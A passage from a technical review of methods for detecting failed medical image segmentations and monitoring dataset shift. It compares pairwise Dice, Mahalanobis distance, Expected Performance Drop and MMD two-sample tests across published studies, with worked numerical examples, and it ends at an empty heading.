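- A *variational autoencoder* learns what experts' outlines look like, then measures how abnormal the predicted outline is.
- The *Mahalanobis distance* uses the scan's features from the middle of the segmentation network.
- *Pairwise Dice* measures how well several predicted outlines of the same scan agree.

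Zenk and colleagues ranked the methods by AURC because it reflects both the quality of the outlines and their order. They illustrate the problem with rank correlation using four outlines whose risks are 0.10, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.72. Swapping the last two in an otherwise perfect ranking does little harm, but swapping the first two puts a poor outline at the top of the list. Both swaps lower the rank correlation equally, whereas the AURC rises from 0.335 to only 0.336 for the first swap and to 0.435 for the second.

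### First at finding outliers, but not at finding failures

Four of the datasets contained outliers. On most of them, the Mahalanobis distance came first when the researchers scored the methods on predicting the outlier label, but it was not among the best at detecting failures. The next table gives the AURC multiplied by 100; lower is better.

| Method | Brain slices | Brain 3D | Heart | Prostate | Covid-19 | Kidney |
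|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Dice, ensemble | 7.6 | 10.5 | 11.8 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 8.4 |
| Pairwise Dice, dropout | 8.1 | 11.3 | 12.8 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 8.9 |
| Quality regression, one network | 9.7 | 11.5 | 13.4 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 9.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one network | 13.3 | 15.3 | 15.0 | 33.7 | 28.5 | 15.1 |
| Average pixel entropy, one network | 15.1 | 20.1 | 14.8 | 27.3 | 36.5 | 16.1 |

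Pairwise Dice between the five members of an ensemble performed best on every dataset. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the accepted outlines of Covid-19 lesions had a Dice score of 0.76 with this method, 0.72 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.64 with average entropy.

Part of the gap arises because an ensemble draws slightly better outlines than a single network. This advantage does not affect the rank correlation between confidence and risk, for which −1 would be perfect. For the prostate, the correlation was −0.81 for pairwise Dice and −0.39 for the Mahalanobis distance. For kidney tumours, the figures were −0.75 and −0.03. The kidney scans contained no deliberate shift to detect, and the Mahalanobis distance gave essentially no information about which outlines were poor.

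Methods trained on examples of good and bad outlines did badly on the prostate, which had only 26 training scans. For instance, a regression model trained on simple features of the uncertainty map and the outline had an AURC of 38.8, against 27.3 for plain average entropy.

Replacing the Dice score with the normalized surface distance changed the rankings only slightly. The main exception was Covid-19, where the Mahalanobis distance sometimes ranked first. Zenk and colleagues suggest that for these scans, unfamiliarity may be a better indicator of boundary errors than of overlap errors.

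### Pairwise Dice, step by step

Pairwise Dice needs no expert outline when it is in use. With an ensemble, it works like this:

1. Train several networks on the same task, each from a different random starting point.
2. Have every network outline the new scan.
3. Calculate the Dice score between each pair of outlines. With *M* networks there are *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs, so five networks give ten.
4. Average the results, and refer the scan if the average is below a threshold.

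Suppose networks A, B and C mark 100, 90 and 110 pixels as tumour. A and B share 76 pixels, A and C share 84, and B and C share 70.

| Pair | Calculation | Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 × 76 / 190 | 0.80 |
| A and C | 2 × 84 / 210 | 0.80 |
| B and C | 2 × 70 / 200 | 0.70 |

The confidence score is the average, about 0.77. It does not have to equal the true Dice score, as long as worse outlines get lower values. The two scores were far apart on one group of Covid-19 scans, where experts may have drawn lesions differently from the people who labelled the training set.

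The method works when networks that agree on easy scans make different mistakes on hard ones. For example, some prostate scans showed a coil placed in the rectum to improve the image, and none of the training scans had one. The networks outlined these scans badly, but they often disagreed about where to draw the outlines, which revealed the failure.

On one kidney scan, the networks marked tissue beyond the kidneys and an additional kidney. Because they agreed on the wrong region, pairwise Dice was high and did not reveal the failure. In the extreme case, if three networks all mark the same 100 pixels of healthy tissue, their pairwise Dice is 1 while the true Dice score is 0.

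Networks can also agree that there is nothing to outline. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) compares two models on 1,223 images and counts a Dice score below 0.50 as a failure. Every case in which both models marked nothing was a failure, compared with only 4.8% of cases in which both marked something. Software often defines the Dice score of two empty outlines as 1, which would give polyps that both models missed the highest possible confidence. A clinic could refer every image with an empty outline, but most images in a screening programme have nothing to mark, so the clinic would have to refer most of them.

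Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, measured how often networks fail on the same images. They trained five networks on overlapping portions of a set of retinal photographs to outline the optic cup, a hollow in the optic nerve, and counted roughly the worst third of outlines as failures. If ρ is the average correlation between the networks' failures, the effective size of a group of *M* networks is:

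Effective size = M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

Five networks have an effective size of 5 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. These five had an effective size of 1.26, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.74. Groups of four models built on different pretrained networks had higher effective sizes, averaging between 1.56 and 2.92 depending on the task, but these were still well below 4.

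Pairwise Dice can still detect failures when the effective size is low, because networks can fail on the same image in different places. Disagreement still works well on newer systems. In *IMPACT-Seg* (2026), a model that outlines anatomical structures, disagreement between five versions of the network identified structures with a Dice score below 0.7 on outside CT and MRI scans, with a failure AUROC between 0.92 and 0.94.

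### When "out-of-distribution" means a poor outline

Woodland and colleagues describe their work as OOD detection, but they label a scan as an outlier when its Dice score is low, so their study tests failure detection. The Mahalanobis distance did much better in this study. They also tried a nearest-neighbour distance, the distance from a scan's features to those of the *k*th closest training scan. The table gives the failure AUROC.

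| Network and test scans | Failures | Softmax baseline | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin UNETR, 27 MRI scans | 14 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Swin UNETR, 352 MRI scans | 7 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| nnU-Net, 352 MRI scans | 349 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| nnU-Net, 248 CT scans | 22 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The distances detected poor outlines better than the other methods on the 352 MRI scans, but worse elsewhere. On the 27 MRI scans, disagreement between repeated runs with dropout separated good and poor outlines perfectly.

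These results are weaker evidence for distances than they appear in the table. The figure of 0.98 is based on 349 failures and only three acceptable outlines. For each distance, the researchers also tried many ways of compressing the features and reported those with the highest AUROC on the test scans. A clinic would have to choose a compression method before knowing the results, and the softmax baseline had no such setting to tune.

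The compression mattered a great deal. Without it, the average Mahalanobis distance in the smallest test was about 1,200 for training scans, 1.47 billion for well-outlined test scans and 1.52 billion for poorly outlined ones. The distance easily separated training scans from test scans but not good outlines from poor ones (failure AUROC 0.48). The gap between training and test scans could be due to the test scans coming from a different hospital, but the features also far outnumbered the training scans, which makes any new scan look remote.

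Even with compression, both distances were unusually high for six scans of one patient who had a large tumour and was missing parts of the liver. The Dice scores for those scans varied widely, so the high distances marked an unusual patient but included some scans that the network had outlined reasonably well.

### Expected Performance Drop

One way to improve OOD detection tests is to weight each outlier by how much it harms the segmentation. *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues, 2023) does this with a measure called Expected Performance Drop (EPD).

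Unlike a classifier shown a new class, a network that outlines lung nodules can still be right about a CT scan of a head, because the correct output is an empty outline. Its performance on unfamiliar scans can therefore be measured.

To calculate EPD, the researchers set the detector's threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar test scans. They then apply it to *n* outliers. If S₀ is the average Dice score on familiar scans and S_i is the score on outlier *i*:

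EPD = (1/n) Σ (S₀ − S_i) 𝟙[the detector accepts scan i]

A lower EPD is better. Suppose S₀ is 0.80 and four outliers have Dice scores of 0.80, 0.75, 0.40 and 0.10. With no detector, the EPD is (0 + 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.70) / 4, or 0.29. A detector that rejects the two worst scans reduces it to 0.01, while one that rejects the two best leaves it at 0.28. Both catch half of the outliers, so their ordinary detection rates would be the same.

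The outliers come from a benchmark that the same team described in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2023). One network outlines lung nodules on chest CT, and another outlines vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour of the nerve for hearing and balance, on brain MRI. The EPD study used 11 of the benchmark's challenges:

- Five for CT: a different scanner, patients with Covid-19, liver scans, head scans and artificially warped tissue.
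- Six for MRI: a different scanner, patients with brain cancer, healthy people and three kinds of simulated artefact.

When Vasiliuk and colleagues scored only the detection of outliers, the best method was a simple one that counts the pixels at each brightness level and compares the counts with those of the training scans. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar scans, it also accepted 25% of outliers on average, compared with 31% for the best neural-network method. Brightness counts can identify a different scanner, but they contain no information about what the segmentation network did with the scan.

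The methods ranked differently by EPD than by outlier AUROC. On MRI, pixel entropy had the worst average outlier AUROC, 0.47, but the best EPD, −0.01. Its EPD was negative because it accepted many unfamiliar scans that the network segmented better than the average familiar one. G-ODIN, which alters the segmentation network itself, had an outlier AUROC of 0.89, but its EPD of 0.06 was slightly worse than the 0.05 with no detector.

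On CT, shift detection was clearly useful. The best three methods reduced the EPD from 0.38 without a detector to 0.15 or 0.16. Most of the gain came from scans that were very different from the training set. For head scans, the same three methods reduced the EPD from 0.29 to 0.01 or less. For chest scans from a different scanner, the best method reduced it from 0.32 to 0.23.

The best safeguard also depends on which errors matter. When Vasiliuk and colleagues compared methods on CT by false alarms instead of Dice scores, the ensemble performed best. They then retrained the segmentation network on artificially varied scans. Without a detector, the retrained network produced the fewest false alarms, and adding a detector made the result worse.

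Zenk and colleagues object that EPD still needs outlier labels and cannot measure failures on familiar scans. EPD averages over outliers only, so it could not score any method on the kidney dataset, where every failure is on a familiar scan. The 95% rule also treats familiar scans as ones to keep, even those the network outlined badly.

EPD would equal the generalized risk at one threshold if its sum covered all incoming scans and its formula used the full risk of each accepted outline instead of the shortfall from S₀. With these changes, researchers would not need to decide which scans are outliers. Generalized risk is also the quantity AUGRC is based on.

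### Recognising the hospital instead of the failure

A test of how well a detector finds failed segmentations can still reward shift detection if it combines scans from several hospitals. Suppose a network's outlines have Dice scores of 0.92 and 0.88 at hospital A, and 0.40 and 0.10 at hospital B. A detector gives hospital B's scans low confidence because of how they look, but within each hospital it gives the worse outline the higher confidence.

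Across the four pooled scans, the detector's AURC is only 0.035 above that of a perfect ranking, while the worst possible ranking would be 0.436 above it, so the detector looks excellent. But at hospital B it would rank the outline that scored 0.10 ahead of the one that scored 0.40, and a radiologist there would do better choosing between them at random.

Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*. They trained networks to outline the prostate on scans from one site and the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, on scans from another. They applied the networks to 86 prostate scans from five other sites and 320 hippocampus cases from two other sites. The average Dice score was 0.89 at one prostate site but 0.18 at another, where a coil in the rectum changed how the scans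 looked.

Their detectors also use the Mahalanobis distance, but apply it to the predicted outline. One measures how far properties of the outline, such as its roundness, flatness and greatest diameter, lie from those of experts' outlines in a labelled reference set. The other paints the outline onto the scan in orange and passes the picture through DINOv3, a general-purpose image network. The detector then keeps only the features of patches the outline touches, gives more weight to patches it covers more fully, and compares these features with the reference set.

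The next table gives the excess AURC (the AURC minus that of a perfect ranking), multiplied by 100. Lower is better. For the within-site figures, the researchers ranked each site's scans separately and averaged the results.

| What the distance measures | Prostate, pooled | Prostate, within site | Hippocampus, pooled | Hippocampus, within site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the outline | 1.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
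| DINOv3 features around the outline | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| DINOv3 features of the whole image | 6.6 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

For the prostate, focusing on the outline reduced the within-site figure from 7.3 to 3.0. The shape score looked much better than the DINOv3 outline score when the sites were pooled, but the two were indistinguishable within sites.

Within sites, the two outline scores also did not differ significantly from a well-established method that aligns each new scan with every reference scan and checks how well the predicted outline fits. Pairwise Dice scored 3.7 on the prostate, with no clear difference from the outline scores, and did somewhat better than them on the hippocampus. Some of the prostate sites had only 12 scans, so a sizeable difference could have gone unnoticed.

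Joham and colleagues recommend reporting both pooled and within-site results. A central team that checks scans from many hospitals benefits from knowing which hospital has the most failures. A hospital that checks only its own scans needs the within-site ranking.

The earlier benchmark by Zenk and colleagues pooled its sites, which should have favoured a detector that recognises hospitals, but the Mahalanobis distance still did poorly. Differences between hospitals also cannot explain all of pairwise Dice's success, because it was just as far ahead on the kidney scans, which had no deliberate change of site.

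### Changing the style of a scan

An ensemble takes a lot of computation because a developer has to train several networks. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (Le, Tran and Le, 2026) instead tests whether one network's outline of a brain tumour changes when the scan appears to come from elsewhere.

Inside the network, each feature has an average value and a spread across the scan. These statistics partly reflect the image's style, which depends on the scanner and its settings. The method stores the statistics of training scans and substitutes them for those of the new scan. For example, if a feature in the new scan has an average of 10 and a spread of 2, a value of 12 is one spread above average. If the stored scan has an average of 20 and a spread of 5, that value becomes 25, which is still one spread above average.

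The network then redraws the tumour from the altered features. The method does this with statistics from four training scans and compares each new outline with the original. A large change suggests that the outline depends on the image's style, so a person reviews the scan.

The researchers trained networks on two collections of scans and tested each network on both, which gave four settings. In each setting, they counted the worst fifth of outlines as failures.

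| Score | Networks needed | Average failure AUROC | Failures caught when reviewing 20% of scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 0.836 | 56% |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | 3 | 0.872 | 65% |
| Change after swapping style | 1 | 0.873 | 64% |
| Change after swapping style, plus entropy | 1 | 0.891 | 67% |

With one network, the style swap matched a three-network ensemble but was not clearly better. In the largest test, with 357 scans, its failure AUROC was 0.893, compared with 0.899 for the ensemble, and its AURC was worse. The researchers also chose the combination with entropy using these same tests, so its lead needs checking on new data. Swapping four sets of statistics took 1.5 seconds per scan, compared with 1.1 for running the ensemble, so the saving comes from training one network instead of three.

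The stored statistics capture style, but Le and colleagues found that they also contain information about how aggressive the tumour is. The method may therefore change some outlines by altering signs of disease, which would be a poor reason to distrust those outlines.

### Is it enough to measure the outline?

The results of Joham and colleagues are the better evidence that a distance can detect failures. Their scores use the same kind of distance as many OOD detectors, but a poor outline changes what they measure. The glioma study measures disagreement between outlines of the same scan, not distance from the training scans, so it is closer to pairwise Dice and adds to the evidence for that approach.

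Measuring the outline is not enough. The variational autoencoder in the benchmark by Zenk and colleagues also judged how normal an outline looked, yet its AURC × 100 was 19.3 on the heart and 22.5 on 3D brain tumours, worse than the Mahalanobis distance on the whole scan. Tumours have no standard shape, which may explain the tumour result but not the heart result, since hearts are fairly regular. Joham and colleagues tested only two organs and warn that lesions may be harder.

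A shape distance might still catch some failures that an ensemble misses. If every network in the ensemble marks an extra kidney, the networks agree closely, but their combined outline has an abnormal shape. None of these studies tested the two kinds of score together on such cases.

*MID* (2026) measures the distance between a batch of scans with their predicted outlines and a reference collection. The distance rose steadily and Dice scores fell as the researchers added stronger artefacts to the scans. Like other batch alarms, one based on this distance would not identify which outlines to correct.

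## Does a shift in incoming scans mean that performance has dropped?

A model can start to perform worse even though no single scan looks unusual. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease, on photographs from several hospitals. The network found between 50% and 79% of the cases that needed referral, depending on the patients' ethnic group, although the lowest figure comes from a group that supplied only about 1% of the photographs. If a clinic used the network mainly for a group on which it does badly, it would miss more disease, yet every photograph would resemble some of the training images. Dataset-shift detection, which compares whole batches of images, is needed to find such a change.

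### How a two-sample test works

The usual tool is a two-sample test, which estimates whether two batches could have come from the same distribution. For chest X-rays, it works like this:

1. Choose a reference window, such as 200 X-rays from a period when the classifier was known to work well, and a current window, such as the latest 200.
2. Turn each X-ray into a short list of numbers. These can be its internal features or the classifier's outputs.
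3. Calculate a distance between the two windows.
4. Mix all 400 X-rays together, deal them at random into two groups of 200, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times.
5. Raise an alarm if the real windows are further apart than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

A common distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines it as the largest difference between two distributions in the average value of any function from a class of smooth functions. Comparing only the averages of the features would miss some changes, such as a shift from a bell curve to a distribution with the same average and variance but a sharper peak and heavier tails.

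There is no need to search through all the functions. With a suitable measure of similarity, the squared MMD depends only on how similar pairs of images are:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference window + average similarity within the current window − 2 × average similarity between the windows

The similarity of two images is often defined as exp(−*d*²/σ), where *d* is the distance between their features and σ is a constant. Suppose each X-ray has a single feature, σ is 4, the reference window contains the values 0 and 1, and the current window contains 2 and 3. The similarity within each window is 0.78, and the average similarity between the windows is 0.405. MMD² is 0.78 + 0.78 − 2 × 0.405, or 0.75.

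Shuffling shows whether 0.75 is unusual. Four X-rays can be split into two windows of two in six ways. The original split and the same split with the windows swapped both give 0.75, and the other four give less. The p-value is the share of splits with a distance at least as large as the real one, here 2/6, or 0.33. Four X-rays are too few for an alarm, even though the windows do not overlap. If each window had four X-rays and the two windows were clearly separated, there would be 70 splits, and the p-value could fall to 2/70, or 0.03.

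With hundreds of X-rays there are too many splits to try, so researchers use a random selection. If they shuffle 999 times and *b* of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one:

p = (1 + b) / (1 + 999)

If nothing has changed, the real split is one more random way of dividing the same pool. As *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains, this gives exact control of false alarms at any sample size. A hospital that raises an alarm when p is below 0.05 will get false alarms from at most 5% of its tests, which is still up to 18 a year if it tests every day.

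### Correct alarms about harmless changes

A test can correctly detect a change in the images that does not harm performance. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran several tests on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found a shift between the training and test images, which were supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, while those in the test set were more open and centred. The p-value for the difference between the sixes was less than one in a billion, but the researchers' check for harm classified the shift as harmless.

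They also split photographs of objects by camera angle, using one half of the full circle as the reference window and the other half as the current one. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles.

A shift in incoming scans is harmful if it worsens some stated measure of performance, and benign otherwise. A p-value cannot distinguish the two because it depends on the number of images as well as the size of the change, so a very small p-value can mean a tiny change in a very large batch. In the retinal study, a shift-detection test trained on 30,000 images could usually detect a batch that contained only women, although the network was about equally accurate at identifying referable disease in women (94%) and men (93%).

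### Two hospitals with new scanners

In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) compared the size of a shift with the change in performance at two hospitals. Their model, PathGen-CLIP, had been trained on 1.6 million pathology images with text, and they did not retrain it. It classifies a small patch of tissue by measuring whether the patch more closely matches the description of a tumour patch or a normal patch.

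Three hospitals that used the same scanner supplied the reference images. Two other hospitals, each with a different scanner, supplied the unfamiliar ones. The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches, half of them with tumour, from each of these two hospitals and measured how far each batch lay from the reference set. They then divided that distance by the average distance for batches drawn from the reference hospitals.

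The performance measure was the diagnostic AUROC, which describes how well the model separates tumour patches from normal ones, not how well a safeguard finds the model's errors.

| | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis shift score, compared with baseline | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in diagnostic AUROC | About −0.25 | About +0.03 to +0.05 |
| Change in average confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

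Performance did not drop at the hospital with the larger Mahalanobis score. MMD was about 25 times its baseline at both hospitals, so it would not have identified the harmful shift either. Guan and Zhou call input shift an "unsigned" measure because it shows that the images have changed but not whether the change helps or hurts the model.

The ratios are huge partly because the baseline is so small. The researchers drew the baseline batches from the same reference set they compared them with, so those distances were bound to be close to zero. A score of 130 times baseline therefore means that the images are easy to tell apart, but it is a poor guide to how different they would look to a pathologist.

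The last row of the table shows the model's confidence, which is calculated from its outputs. The confidence of a batch is twice the average distance of *p* from 0.5, where *p* is the predicted probability of tumour. For example, two patches with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 are 0.4 and 0.3 away from 0.5, an average of 0.35, so their confidence is 0.7. Confidence fell at the hospital where performance fell and rose slightly where performance improved, so it looks like a better warning than the shift score.

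Two hospitals are too few to establish that confidence moves in the same direction as performance. The 20 batches from each hospital are overlapping samples of the same images, so they are not 20 independent tests, and a signal that went up or down at random would match the direction of both performance changes a quarter of the time. The size of the confidence change was also misleading, since a drop of about 0.05 accompanied a severe loss of performance while a rise of about 0.1 accompanied a small gain.

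### A change that cannot affect the output

Guan and Zhou observed one case in which a large shift did no harm. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) used the way a classifier's last layer works to construct shifts that could not do harm.

The last layer multiplies each internal feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a classifier has two features, *A* and *B*, and one output:

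Output = 2A + B

For an X-ray with *A* = 3 and *B* = 4, the output is 2 × 3 + 4 = 10. If *A* rises by 1 and *B* falls by 2, the output is 2 × 4 + 2, which is still 10. The null space of the last layer is the set of all feature changes, like this one, that leave the output the same.

The same calculation works for any number of features and outputs. If the matrix *W* contains the weights, the part of a feature change *v* that lies in the null space is:

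v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv

The symbol ⁺ stands for a generalised inverse, which in the example is division by 5 (2² + 1²). A change that adds 5 to *A* and nothing to *B* would raise the output by 10. The formula subtracts the part responsible for that rise, 4 from *A* and 2 from *B*. This leaves +1 for *A* and −2 for *B*, the harmless change from the example.

A real classifier has many more features than outputs, so it has a large null space. The two chest X-ray classifiers that Badea and colleagues tested each have 1,024 features, and the researchers used five of the outputs, for findings such as an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. The features can therefore move in 1,019 independent directions without affecting any of those five outputs.

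For each classifier, they took the direction in which the reference features varied most and kept only the part in the null space of all 18 outputs. They then moved every X-ray's features in the resulting direction by a small, medium or large amount, which gave six cases. A feature monitor and an output monitor each compared 200 altered X-rays with 200 unaltered ones, using MMD and 999 shuffles.

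The feature monitor raised an alarm in all six cases and the output monitor in none. The outputs were identical to at least 13 decimal places. The changes were within the range seen when the researchers altered the X-rays themselves, so the alarms were not simply due to an extremely large shift.

These six alarms correctly detected a change in the features, but predictions had not become worse in any of these cases.

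### Thirty ways to alter an X-ray

Badea and colleagues also altered 2,000 chest X-rays in ten ways, each at three strengths. The alterations included changing the brightness, adding noise, blurring or rotating the images, and covering the centre. They tested each alteration with two classifiers, which gave 60 tests. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of them and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered X-rays, each monitor raised an alarm in only one or two of 30 windows per classifier.

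Many of the alterations did little harm, so the gap does not mean that the output monitor missed half of the harmful shifts. By one measure, calibration, 22 of the 60 results were better than those on the unaltered X-rays.

The null space, which consists of the directions in which features can change without affecting the five outputs, helps to explain why features are so easily disturbed. At the median alteration, about 87% of the change in the features (measured by squared distance) lay in these directions, so most of the change that a feature monitor could detect had no effect on the predictions. The remaining 13% is still far more than the 0.5% expected from a change in a random direction, so the alterations did affect the predictions.

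To find out which signals predict a loss of performance, the researchers fitted a simple formula that converts each signal into a predicted loss, using nine types of alteration and one classifier. They then tested the formula on the tenth type and the other classifier. Their baseline always predicted the average loss from the nine types. The table gives each signal's prediction error divided by the baseline's, so a figure below 1 means that the signal predicted the loss better than the baseline.

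| Signal | Rise in Brier score | Fall in diagnostic AUROC | Fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in average predicted probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| MMD between predicted probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Shift in average features | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| MMD between features | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The shift in average probabilities best predicted a rise in the Brier score, and the feature signals were no better than the baseline. The ranking was nearly reversed for AUROC and F1. F1, calculated at a fixed threshold, combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of diseased patients found.

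One signal cannot track every performance measure, because a change can make the predicted probabilities less accurate without altering the ranking of patients, which determines the AUROC. The shift in average probabilities also has a built-in advantage in tracking the Brier score, because that score is calculated from the same probabilities.

Badea and colleagues planned only the Brier comparison in advance and present the other columns as descriptive. A more serious limitation is that both main classifiers fell short of the diagnostic AUROC of 0.75 that the protocol required on unaltered X-rays, scoring 0.733 and 0.714. The protocol did not say what to do in that case. The researchers kept the classifiers and restricted their claims to what the monitors measure, without drawing conclusions about clinical use.

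They later repeated the experiment with two other classifiers that scored 0.765 and 0.772. The feature monitor again raised six alarms and the output monitor raised none. This null-space result was expected because it follows from algebra and does not require an accurate classifier. The harm predictions changed more. Feature signals now predicted the Brier score better than the baseline did, although the shift in average probabilities was still the best predictor.

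All 30 alterations were also synthetic. A new scanner may change contrast, noise and sharpness together, and the staff and patients may change at the same time. The 97% and 52% alarm rates therefore apply only to these alterations and are not estimates of how often a hospital's monitors would raise an alarm.

### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

The difference between measures also matters with real scans. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system at two British screening services without letting it influence care. They had set its thresholds using images from about 2016, and the trial began in 2023.

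The diagnostic AUROC was 0.98, the same as in the researchers' earlier study of historical images. But at the chosen thresholds, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers had wanted the system's recall rate to stay within two percentage points of that reader's.

After about two weeks they changed the thresholds, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, the second still more than five points above the human rate. Newer equipment was one likely cause of the problem. In the historical images, the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model from the same manufacturer.

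This shift was harmless as measured by AUROC, but it would have harmed the women called back unnecessarily. A hospital therefore has to choose its measure of harm before it can say whether a shift was harmful, and that measure has to take into account the threshold the hospital uses.

A shift in patients can make a network less accurate overall and still reduce the share of referable cases it misses. In the retinal study, the network graded 87% of photographs correctly when the patient had no other eye disease and 84% when there was one. It detected 58% of referable cases in patients with no other eye disease and 82% in those with one, so a shift towards patients with several eye diseases would have both effects.

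### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

The arrival of COVID-19 provided a natural test of drift detection. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system near Toronto. From March 2020, hazy patches in both lungs became much more common and fewer people came to hospital with other illnesses, and both changes were obvious to radiologists.

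The researchers monitored a classifier for 14 findings. They repeatedly compared 500 X-rays from one period with 500 from an earlier one, using MMD on a combination of image features and the classifier's outputs. The test detected the start and end of the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's diagnostic AUROC, averaged over the findings, barely changed.

They then simulated milder changes by adding patients of one kind to a batch of 4,000 X-rays. The tests could detect a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65. The researchers could not explain the difference, and they warn that a monitor might be worse at detecting changes that affect certain groups.

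Batch size mattered too. With 4,000 X-rays, the test could detect a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it did not detect even the largest increase tried. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays, so an alarm could come too late to be useful.

Kore and colleagues conclude that aggregate performance is a poor proxy for drift. Their results also show that drift is a poor proxy for aggregate performance, since the test detected drift from COVID-19 while the average AUROC held steady. Examining the inputs can reveal whether the patients have changed, but finding out whether the classifier still works requires measuring its performance.

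However, the shift could still have been harmful even though the AUROC was stable. The AUROC was averaged over 14 findings, so a fall of 0.14 for one finding would lower the average by only 0.01. When the researchers changed the mix of hospitals in a batch, the averaged measures moved by less than 3%, while F1 scores for individual diseases moved more. AUROC would also have missed a problem with thresholds like the one in the mammography trial. And COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the classifier could score well without recognising the new disease.

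### Reasons to monitor the inputs anyway

Kore and colleagues still recommend drift detection because a hospital cannot measure performance continuously if true diagnoses take weeks to arrive or are expensive to collect. Such a hospital can use drift alarms to decide when to pay for a new evaluation.

If the hospital checks a sample of cases every month, drift can make the sample unrepresentative. Suppose a triage system's alerts are wrong 8% of the time for men and 20% of the time for women, and 90% of the patients are men. The hospital checks 90 men and 10 women and measures an error rate of 9.2%, below its limit of 10%. If the patients later become 90% women, the true error rate rises to 18.8%, but a hospital that still checks 90 men and 10 women will keep measuring 9.2%. A drift alarm would give it a reason to change the sample.

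Third, software may extract the diagnoses from radiologists' reports. A change in the patients may also change how radiologists write about them, and so make the extracted diagnoses a less accurate standard for the hospital to measure performance against. The study itself obtained its diagnoses this way, so its finding that performance was stable through the pandemic assumes that the software was as accurate during the pandemic as before it.

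Kore and colleagues accept that drift detection is not necessary for safety when true diagnoses are prompt, complete and correct. Drift detection can still help explain why performance has changed, or show that a model works for a wider range of patients than expected.

### When errors rise and the inputs look stable

A missed drop in performance is more dangerous than an alarm raised when performance has not dropped, and it can occur even with a well-designed test.

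The simplest reason a shift test can miss a drop in performance is that the test is weak. In the retinal study, the network graded 89% of the best photographs correctly but only 84% of those of adequate quality. Koch and colleagues simulated a clinic that received only the adequate ones. With 500 photographs, their MMD-based test detected the shift 42% of the time. A different test, which trains a network to tell the two batches apart, detected it every time.

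A shift may also affect only some scans. In tests on small photographs and handwritten digits, Rabanser and colleagues detected 84% of shifts when every image in a batch of 1,000 had changed, but 54% when one in ten had. If one of a hospital's ten scanners develops a fault, scans from the other nine make the shift harder to detect.

In other cases, the feature change is small but in a damaging direction. In the example with two features, the smallest change that raises the output by 1 is +0.4 for *A* and +0.2 for *B*. The harmless change of +1 and −2 is five times as large, so a monitor that measures only the size of a change would score it higher.

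Badea and colleagues produced this situation in their two additional classifiers. They made the smallest feature changes that would raise all five outputs by a fixed amount. At the two larger amounts, the Brier score got worse in all four cases, and the output monitor raised an alarm each time but the feature monitor never did. In the two main classifiers, the feature monitor detected five of six such changes, so whether it misses them depends on the model.

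Compressing the features also makes a monitor miss some changes. The monitor in that study kept only 64 combinations of the 1,024 features. When the researchers moved the features in a direction outside those 64, it raised no alarms in six attempts. Those changes were harmless, but the monitor would also miss a harmful change in such a direction.

Finally, the images may stay the same while the outcomes associated with them change. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19. If its training patients were all unvaccinated, it would greatly overestimate the risk of death once most people had been vaccinated. An unvaccinated patient and a vaccinated patient could have near-identical X-rays but different chances of survival.

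A two-sample test on images cannot detect a change that affects only the relationship between images and outcomes. The test compares the distribution of images, *p*(*x*), in two periods, but the error rate also depends on the probability of each outcome given the image, *p*(*y* | *x*). If *p*(*x*) stays the same, so do the distributions of the model's features and outputs, because the model calculates both from the image. The hospital can learn of the change only by tracking its patients' outcomes or by knowing that treatment has changed.

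### What an alarm should lead to

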